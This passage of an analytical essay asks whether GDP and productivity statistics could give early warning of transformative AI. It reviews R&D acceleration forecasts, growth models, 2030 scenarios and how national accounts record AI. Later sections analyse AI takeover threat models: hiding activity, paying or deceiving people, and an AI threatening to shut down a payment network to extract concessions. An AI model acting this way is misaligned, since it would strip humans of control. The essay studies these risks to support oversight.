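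Which picture fits better depends on how much computing power researchers can save on experiments, for example by running smaller ones or better predicting which ones are worth running. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress, but that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. A growing supply of chips would raise the limit in either case, though chips take time to make.

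The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has changed its forecasts sharply because it finds the case for continued acceleration strong. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on November 10, every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down a great deal. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 percent.

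Their main reason is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's finding. If that estimate is wrong, much of the case for the change is lost. The group has also moved its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after a period in which the group's dates had moved later.

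If the new forecast is right, however, there would be little time for a warning to appear in economic statistics. Even if their sales quadrupled every year, AI companies would add only about half a percentage point to American growth by mid-2027, and AI might surpass the best human researchers later that year. For growth to speed up clearly before then, businesses using AI would have to gain much more from it than they paid, within months.

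### Abilities are not control

We can't infer an AI system's goals, or what people will let it do, from its abilities. An accountant may know how to embezzle money but have no wish to do it, or no access to the accounts. To take control, an AI system would need the abilities, something that led it to use them for that purpose, and an opportunity that people failed to prevent.

Faster AI research is a reason to expect more dangerous models later, but it does not show that existing models could overpower anyone. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of research. Cotra, of METR, thinks the company has crossed it, and on November 10 Anthropic announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models. Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July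 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it finds that those models may already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

None of the studies measured AI's ability to take control. METR examined benchmark scores and research speed, OpenAI counted completed tasks, and Epoch AI compared models mostly on their ability to exploit flaws in test software. An AI attempting a real takeover would also face people who notice, disconnect computers, freeze bank accounts and call the police. Most of the routes to power that Kokotajlo describes depend on influencing people, but none of these studies tested whether AI could persuade a minister or a company's board to act against their interests.

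The evidence is therefore much better for when AI could speed up growth (G) than for when it could end human control (C). AI may soon be able to speed up growth, judging by its progress on paid work. Faster AI research could also bring C closer without any visible sign in the economy.

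## How long new abilities take to raise output

Even if AI can soon do enough paid work to speed up economic growth, companies need time to put it to use, a delay called g in the formula for warning time. With Davidson's median head start of about three years, a publication lag of six months and a loss of control one year after dangerous abilities arrive, growth statistics give a warning only if g is shorter than three and a half years.

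### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took far longer. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, the steam technologies behind America's industrial revolution took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity growth. After the electric motor and the internal combustion engine were developed, productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for about 25 years, and the pace then doubled for a decade from 1915. With computers, growth was again slow for about 25 years, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Growth picked up between 1995 and 2005.

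The length of the lag depends on when one thinks a technology arrived and when its effects began. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. Much of the delay came from reorganizing work, as in the factories Narayanan describes. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the switch to the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

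AI could spread faster, because most companies already have computers and internet connections. Shenk adds that AI might speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork. But in the example above, growth could serve as a warning only if companies adapted to AI about six or seven times as fast as they adapted to computers.

Growth might not accelerate at all. The economist Charles Jones observes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. He still thinks AI could well make growth accelerate (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). But in his slides of the same title, he raises the more pessimistic possibility that the great inventions of the past only kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be as important as electricity was and growth could still stay at 2 percent.

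### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of the historical delay to measurement error. To benefit from a new technology, companies have to train workers, adapt software and redesign how they operate. Much of this investment never appears in the accounts, so the people doing the work seem to produce nothing. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the unrecorded investment starts to raise output, so a graph of the error over time is shaped like a J.

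Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 10 percent more than before.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Full output | Recorded growth | Full growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million | | |
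| 1 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $10.0 million | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $10.0 million | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $11.0 million | $0 | $11.0 million | 16% | 10% |

Because hours and equipment stay the same, measured total factor productivity changes by the same percentage as recorded output. It first falls by 5 percent, even though nothing has gone wrong, and later rises by 16 percent, while full output has risen by only 10 percent. Part of that 10 percent is the return on the $1 million the company spent on the redesign, rather than technological progress.

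Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that unrecorded AI investment might have amounted to 0.55 percent of American output in 2017, when the industry was much smaller. But unrecorded investment, even a large amount, hides growth only while it keeps rising. For 7 percent growth to look like 2 percent for three years, unrecorded investment would have to rise from zero to about 13 percent of total output, including the unrecorded part, or more than $4 trillion a year in the United States. The J-curve could obscure the first signs of an acceleration, but probably not a lasting boom.

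### Weak links

Growth can also stay slow when economic statistics are accurate. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Making the rest of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it. Economists use the term "weak links" when tasks depend on one another in this way, so the slowest to improve limit total output. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones to solve.

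Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around this idea. Its results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose the elasticity is one half and office work accounts for a third of spending. Let X be the amount of office work and Z the amount of everything else, both equal to 1 today. Then

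1 / output = (1/3) / X + (2/3) / Z

and output is also 1 today. Doubling the amount of office work raises output to 1.2, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.43. If AI supplies unlimited office work, the first term disappears. Output is then

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

Unlimited office work makes the economy only 50 percent larger, because the amount of everything else has not changed.

This calculation leaves the former office workers idle. Suppose that before automation people did all the work for equal pay, so a third of them worked in offices. If those workers move to the other tasks, Z rises by half and output reaches 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

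Let s be the unlimited tasks' share of spending. If the elasticity σ is below one and the freed workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If the workers move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the gain in output when s is one third.

| Elasticity | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 66% |
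| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Most estimates of how easily machines can replace workers across the whole economy are below one, and they argue that these estimates set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also note that computers' share of American income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew rapidly. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall, because people then spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes abundant.

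In an even more cautious example from Jones's published article, AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives this figure for an elasticity of 0.2 if the freed workers stay idle. At low elasticities, most of the possible gain comes from workers moving to other tasks, so the gain depends heavily on how quickly an accountant can become a nurse or an electrician.

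These are limits on the size of the economy, not on how fast it can reach that size. A gain of 50 percent within five years would add more than 8 percentage points a year to growth, which would be obvious in the statistics. A gain of 19 percent over twenty years would add less than one point a year.

### Simulations of slow acceleration

In the full version of Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also helps people produce new ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible, so growth accelerates, but slowly. The baseline assumes that machines keep improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950.

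The authors describe their numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed twice.

| Version | Income above trend after 20 years | Income above trend after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% |
| May 2026 (Jones's slides) | 4% | 15% |

All three versions imply that AI would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the first 20 years. The average revision to a quarter's growth rate is several times larger.

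Jones and Tonetti also compare two long-run cases. In one, machines can eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In the other, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so in this model ordinary growth gives almost no evidence about whether full automation is coming.

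A much faster version of the model assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In Jones's slides, growth in this version reaches 13 percent by 2040. But the path starts with growth above 4 percent, so American growth would first have to rise to about twice its long-run rate.

The slow baseline depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks companies had automated at different dates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for these estimates, and in January they called them the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The forecasts for 2040 and 2060 depend on ChatGPT's estimates, but the general argument about weak links does not.

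In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that past automation is a poor guide because AI can now learn many kinds of tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for decades in work such as comforting a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

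This objection is weakest on timing, because it requires robots to be able to do general physical work within a few years, and Shenk notes that they still struggle to fold laundry and wash dishes. A stronger point is that growth doesn't require every kind of work. If machines could do all the work in companies that build robots, mines and power plants for one another, that part of the economy could grow very fast even while people remained essential elsewhere, such as in kindergartens.

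Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, starts from computing power instead of the history of automation. It links computing power and better algorithms to the share of work that AI can automate, and then to economic output. Users can change its assumptions on a website. Jones and Tonetti cite Epoch AI's work among studies that raise the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates both production and research. The two approaches differ mainly on whether more computing power will keep letting AI automate new tasks, or whether tasks that are hard to automate will hold output back.

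### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also worked with the economist Anton Korinek and others on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a study of how much AI could change the American economy by 2030. They describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios but don't assign them probabilities. They assume in all three that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

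| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
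| Labor share (60% in 2024) | about 59% | about 56% | 45% |
| Jobs | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment 4% lower | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

The labor shares for the modest and substantial scenarios come from putting the paper's assumptions into its equations. Cognitive workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of the workforce. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half the work they do today, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year.

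To estimate the gain in total factor productivity, the authors multiply labor's share of income by the share of work done with AI and by the cost saving, which they express in logarithms. For the substantial scenario this gives

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest in additional computers and other equipment to do the automated work.

The scenarios start out nearly the same but differ greatly by 2030. In mid-2026, AI can affect 14 percent of work in each, and workers or companies use it for a tenth of that work. The table shows the assumed share of all work done with AI in each scenario.

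| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

For mid-2026, the productivity formula gives a total gain of about 0.25 percent in the modest scenario and 0.38 percent in the extreme one. No statistical agency could reliably detect the difference. Almost all of the economic divergence in these scenarios comes after 2027, so someone watching GDP might not recognize the extreme scenario until 2028. Growth would then be impossible to overlook, but there would be little time to act if dangerous abilities were arriving too.

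In the model, AI has only a small effect through new discoveries. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. AI increases research spending only by raising GDP, because it does not change the share of GDP that goes to research. Physical tasks still hold research back, and new ideas take decades to accumulate. These ideas also don't improve AI. The pace of AI improvement is an assumption that already includes any benefit from AI speeding up AI research. The authors call their estimate of the innovation effect a likely lower bound.

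The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could speed up growth, and recessions caused by displaced workers spending less, which could slow it. It also leaves out politics and catastrophic risks. Its forecast of 15 percent growth therefore assumes that nothing goes badly wrong, and the model cannot represent people losing control of the economy.

### What economists and forecasters expect

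In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026 about what advanced AI would do to the American economy. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

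The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and outdo every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents were told that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

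Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth by 2050 was only 3.5 percent under that scenario, compared with 2.5 percent overall. Experts across the groups forecast about 4 percent. Economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed roughly half of the decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

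To explain such modest growth, the economists cited the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, an aging population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Several noted that no rich country had ever sustained growth above 10 percent. Such precedents are weaker evidence than usual, because no country has ever had machines that could do most human work at the same cost. Some respondents also mentioned war, social collapse or existential risk, so someone who forecasts low growth does not necessarily expect a calm transition.

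The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Most of the disagreement about growth would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how capable AI would be in 2030.

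### Why ordinary growth settles little

The survey's rapid scenario has more capable AI than Korinek and Jones's extreme scenario, which includes no advances in robotics. Yet economists expect growth of 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, while Korinek and Jones's model gives 15 percent in the extreme one. Much of the difference comes from adoption. Korinek and Jones assume that by 2030 people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect, while survey respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly companies would adopt it. Shenk finds that published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade vary even more, from 0.1 to 30 percent.

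Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with AI having only a small economic effect, but also with the early stage of an enormous one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* makes the same point about the labor market, where AI's measured effects have been relatively small so far.

Suppose someone gives the extreme path a 20 percent chance and a modest path 80 percent. If ordinary growth in 2026 is certain on the modest path and 90 percent likely on the extreme one, seeing it should lower their estimate for the extreme path only to about 18 percent. Ordinary growth in 2029 would be much stronger evidence. If it were still certain on the modest path but only 5 percent likely on the extreme one, it should lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

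Growth figures can eventually settle much of the dispute about AI's economic effects, but they are least informative in the early years, when a warning would be most useful.

### Whether bottlenecks would also slow a takeover

Jones wants people to use the years of slow growth to prepare, though they may have less time than slow growth suggests. He argues that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even while they delay its benefits, because breaking one essential link in a chain can do great harm even when improving it would do little good.

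Under the earlier formula, losing software can lower output much more than adding software can raise it. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited software would raise output by only 2 percent, but losing 90 percent of existing software would reduce output by 15 percent. Jones's examples of possible harm are someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

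His argument is about damage, not control. An attack that destroyed most software would show up in GDP within months, but people might still be in charge afterwards. To take over, an AI system would have to keep its power after people noticed and began to resist.

Some bottlenecks would hold back a takeover more than others. If hospitals and construction companies are slow to adopt AI, output grows more slowly, but that does little to stop a system from manipulating officials or breaking into government computers. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow both economic growth and a takeover, because every AI system needs them. A lack of capable robots would delay growth, but it would not stop a system that could keep people working for it.

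A takeover also has weak links, so one outstanding ability may not be enough. An AI system might be superb at hacking but poor at hiding its activities or keeping its computers running, and failure at any of these could be enough to stop it. However, the system might be able to pay people to do what it could not do itself, or deceive them into doing it.

Bottlenecks protect better against gradual disempowerment. As long as some essential tasks need people, workers can earn a living from them and can threaten to stop working. In Jones and Tonetti's case where 3 percent of tasks always need people, the labor share eventually rises toward 100 percent. That would remove one of the main causes of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although people could still hand over political and cultural decisions to AI.

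An AI system could use an essential task as leverage, just as workers can. For example, a system that controlled the country's payment network could demand concessions by threatening to shut it down. If people gave in, the network would keep running and GDP might not change.

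## How national accounts record AI activity and what they show so far

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has no separate product category for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) explain in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is spread across broader categories such as software, research and computer services. Output might therefore be growing faster than measured GDP. If so, part of the apparent delay between AI's new abilities and their economic effects would be measurement error.

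### How each kind of AI spending enters GDP

The table shows how $100 of spending on AI directly affects American GDP. It ignores any later effect on productivity.

| $100 spent on | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made abroad | Investment of $100 and imports of $100 | None |
| A data center building, using American labor and materials | Investment | +$100 |
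| Developing a model in-house | Investment, valued at cost | +$100 |
| A household's AI subscription | Consumption | +$100 |
| A foreign company's subscription to American AI | Exports | +$100 |
| An American company's AI subscription | Intermediate input | None, unless the company's own final sales change |
| Running a free chatbot | No sale to record | None |

Most spending on AI hardware falls in the first row. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Asia make most of the chips, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) warns that the accounts may understate the American contribution. Suppose a $100 server from Taiwan includes $40 for an American company's chip design. The full $100 counts as an import, so statisticians should also record $40 of exported design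 services. If they miss those exports, measured GDP is $40 too low.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that imports account for about 90 percent of spending on computers but only 10 percent of spending on construction. At those rates, the campus would directly add about $3 billion to American GDP. For the boom as a whole, Furman assumes an import share of 75 percent, which implies that equipment makes up more of the spending than it does for this campus.

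Once the data center opens, its services can add to GDP as well. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully used data center could add as much to GDP in a year as it cost to build, if customers pay the advertised prices and are final users.

The accounts value a laboratory's new model at cost, as they do the AI system that the print shop developed for itself. Suppose two laboratories each spend $1 billion on a new model, and one model is mediocre while the other can do the work of the best human researchers. At first, both enter the accounts as $1 billion of investment. If better methods later let a laboratory build an equally good model for $500 million, recorded investment falls.

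When companies buy AI services, the effect on GDP is less direct. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI provider contributes $25 and the software company $75. If a much better code generator cost only $5 and the program still sold for $100, the provider would contribute $5 and the software company $95, so GDP would still rise by $100.

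A better price index for the code generator would not change this total either. If statisticians decided that the AI provider's real output had doubled, they would also have to double the real input that the software company used. Growth would move from the software company's industry to the AI provider's. GDP would change only if the software company produced more or better programs, and statisticians can count additional programs without knowing that AI helped write them.

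Free services are harder to count. An AI company that gives away a chatbot still has to rent computers, but its loss offsets the computer owner's income in the accounts. *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, a paper by BEA economists and a colleague, estimates how GDP would change if statisticians treated free content as barter, with users receiving advertising or marketing in exchange for the content. This would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The economists think AI probably explains the increase. But the estimate covers all free content from companies, including advertising-supported media, so AI accounts for only part of the 0.22 points.

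National accounts treat trade between AI systems like trade between their owners. If one company's AI buys translations from another company's AI, the accounts record an intermediate purchase. Millions of such purchases could greatly raise gross output without changing GDP. If both systems belong to the same company, there may be no sale to record.

An AI system without a clear owner would be a bigger problem, because national accounts assign activity to units such as companies and households. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that the value such systems produce may not reach any clearly identifiable legal person, and propose a registry linking each system to one. Statisticians would still see some of the activity, because ordinary companies would report any sales of electricity or machines to an ownerless system.

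### What the 2025 international rules change

National statistical agencies follow a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025. Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI, crypto and digital services* describes it as the first to cover AI.

The new rules have a larger effect on data than on AI. When a company collects and organizes data for its own long-term use, the cost now counts as investment and raises GDP. In experimental BEA estimates, this change raises average annual US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On*, an article about the new method.

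Statisticians will report AI as a separate part of software investment, which would make some AI spending easier to find but would not by itself change GDP. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) slides *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, they will value purchased AI at its market price and AI developed in-house at its cost. Two models developed in-house for $1 billion each would therefore still enter the accounts at the same value, even if one were much more capable.

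Putting the rules into practice will take time. The Statistical Commission asked for more guidance on the treatment of data, and the IMF lists experiments with valuing AI software as a priority. Highfill and colleagues suggest a separate "satellite account" for AI, like those BEA already publishes for tourism and the digital economy. The account would combine AI activity from many industries without changing how statisticians calculate GDP.

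### An attempt to measure the AI economy

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a first estimate of what such an account might show. Korinek is one of the economists behind the three scenarios for 2030 and works at the Anthropic Institute. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

One estimate of spending on AI computing starts from the electricity that American data centers use for AI. It uses the power consumption of each type of chip to calculate how many hours the chips ran, then multiplies those hours by the price of renting the chips. The result is $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Estimates from worldwide chip sales are broadly consistent with these figures.

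The next step is to separate the computing used to run models for users from the computing used to develop new ones. Companies publish little about this split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that each use takes half.

To adjust for quality, they then find the cheapest model at each level of test performance each month and track its price per token, a piece of text roughly as long as a word. This price falls by about 97 percent a year. But models' answers to test questions become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an equally good answer falls more slowly, by about 94 percent a year.

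Spending on running models grows about 2.4-fold a year. If a given amount of AI work costs only 6 percent of what it cost a year earlier, the quantity grows by a factor of

2.4 / 0.06 = 40

Korinek and McKelvey's unrounded figures give about 39. For model development, they estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. The amount of physical computing also roughly triples each year, so the quantity of development work grows about ninefold.

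To turn these figures into an "AI GDP", Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI laboratories and data centers are on an island that buys electricity, labor and chips from the human economy and sells AI services to it. New models count as investment, and new chips cancel out because the island imports them. They assume that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
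|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for model development | 18 | 45 | 110 |
| AI services | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| Minus electricity | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minus labor | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |

The total of about $250 billion in 2025 is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines and less than 1 percent of American GDP. The $164 billion for AI services is well above the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. The estimate also covers other providers, and it is not a measure of actual sales because it assigns a value to free use.

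Korinek and McKelvey find that AI GDP, adjusted for quality, grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the American economy. But nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure is better evidence of how much AI work computers could do than of how much that work was worth.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed directly into final output. They present these figures as an upper bound. The true effect is probably far smaller, because an accounting firm that can afford 40 times as much AI does not complete 40 times as many tax returns. GDP would already include any extra returns it did complete.

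The upper bound also depends on how well test scores measure usefulness. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that models do very well on tests but are only beginning to be useful across the economy. People may also use powerful models for trivial tasks. Data on AI companies' profit margins are also poor, and if competition cut those margins, prices would fall even if AI did not become cheaper to run.

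When productivity growth slowed as the internet spread, many economists wondered whether statisticians were missing much of the value of digital services. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier research concluding that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The errors also did not match the pattern of the slowdown across countries. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that errors in measuring AI significantly affect GDP growth today.

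Korinek and McKelvey think AI may eventually be different because it can replace workers. Better computers and free websites were useful only when people spent time using them, which limited both the gains and the possible measurement error. AI that works without people would not have this limit. Its price might also stop falling so fast once companies compare it with human wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The growth in AI's capacity could then start to appear in GDP. If Korinek and McKelvey are right, this could happen abruptly after years of ordinary growth, with little warning in the GDP data.

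### What building AI has added to GDP

The accounts already show the construction boom clearly. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues quote Furman as saying information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of that year.

But demand for imported servers adds to other countries' production. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than a percentage point to American growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports, and only about 0.3 points after subtracting them. The table uses the GDP estimates available when they wrote, in January 2026.

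| 2025, annual rates | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Contribution of technology investment, minus imports | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Contribution of consumer spending | 0.4 points | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

On average, investment in information technology accounted for about a fifth of growth over these nine months. The accounts do not separate AI from other information technology, so this figure probably overstates AI's share.

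Imports still offset much of the AI boom in 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that revisions to third-quarter data raised the estimates of both AI-related investment and AI-related imports. Their contributions to GDP growth roughly canceled out, because imports are subtracted when calculating GDP.

Furman estimates that the data center construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Because the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. He simulated the economy without the boom using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which includes effects such as higher interest rates. By that quarter, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that.

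The accompanying stock market boom had a similar effect, because people spend more when their shares rise in value. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Furman warns in *What If?*, his collection of similar simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and may understate some effects. Even if the true effect were twice as large, it would explain little of recent growth.

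A data center adds to GDP during construction even if nobody later finds a use for it. Furman estimates that if both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. The boom is good evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but it would look much the same whether AI was about to transform the economy or disappoint them.

### What using AI has added to productivity

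If using AI makes companies more productive, the effect should be strongest where AI use is most common. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) tests this by comparing 61 American industries before and after 2021. It counts an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022, such as information or professional services.

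| Average annual growth in total factor productivity | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

The two changes differ by about 2.1 percentage points a year, which would be a very large benefit if AI caused all of it. About two-fifths of the difference comes from a decline in the other industries, and anything that affected the two groups differently in those years, including the recovery from the pandemic, could have contributed.

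In the surveys behind the study, only 5.2 percent of companies reported using AI in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023. If a tenth of the companies in AI-intensive industries used AI, and those users were of average size, their annual productivity growth would have had to rise by about 20 percentage points for AI alone to explain the difference.

The result also depends on when Highfill and Samuels measure AI use. When they classify industries by their use in 2018, the effect on productivity is no longer statistically significant. But both versions suggest that AI reduces the labor companies need. Their follow-up paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), also finds an association between heavier AI use and lower prices. This evidence is too early and too weak to show the effect of the much more capable systems that came later.

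More recent figures for labor productivity, or output per hour of work, have started a dispute. Productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown about 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the rising part of the J-curve. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, also sees a large contribution from AI. He notes that output in information and communications technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment there fell. But many companies in this industry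 build AI or supply those that do, so its growth is weak evidence of AI's effect on other industries.

CSIS finds that the pattern across industries does not clearly show that technology is the cause. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute most of the increase to changes that began before generative AI spread. They find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, because most companies use it lightly or not at all. Furman sees some signs of an effect but calls them "debatable and not large".

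Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 percent annualized productivity growth for that quarter. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, later raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. GDP growth also rose, from 2.2 percent in the second quarter to 4.3 percent in the third, but one strong quarter can easily be noise.

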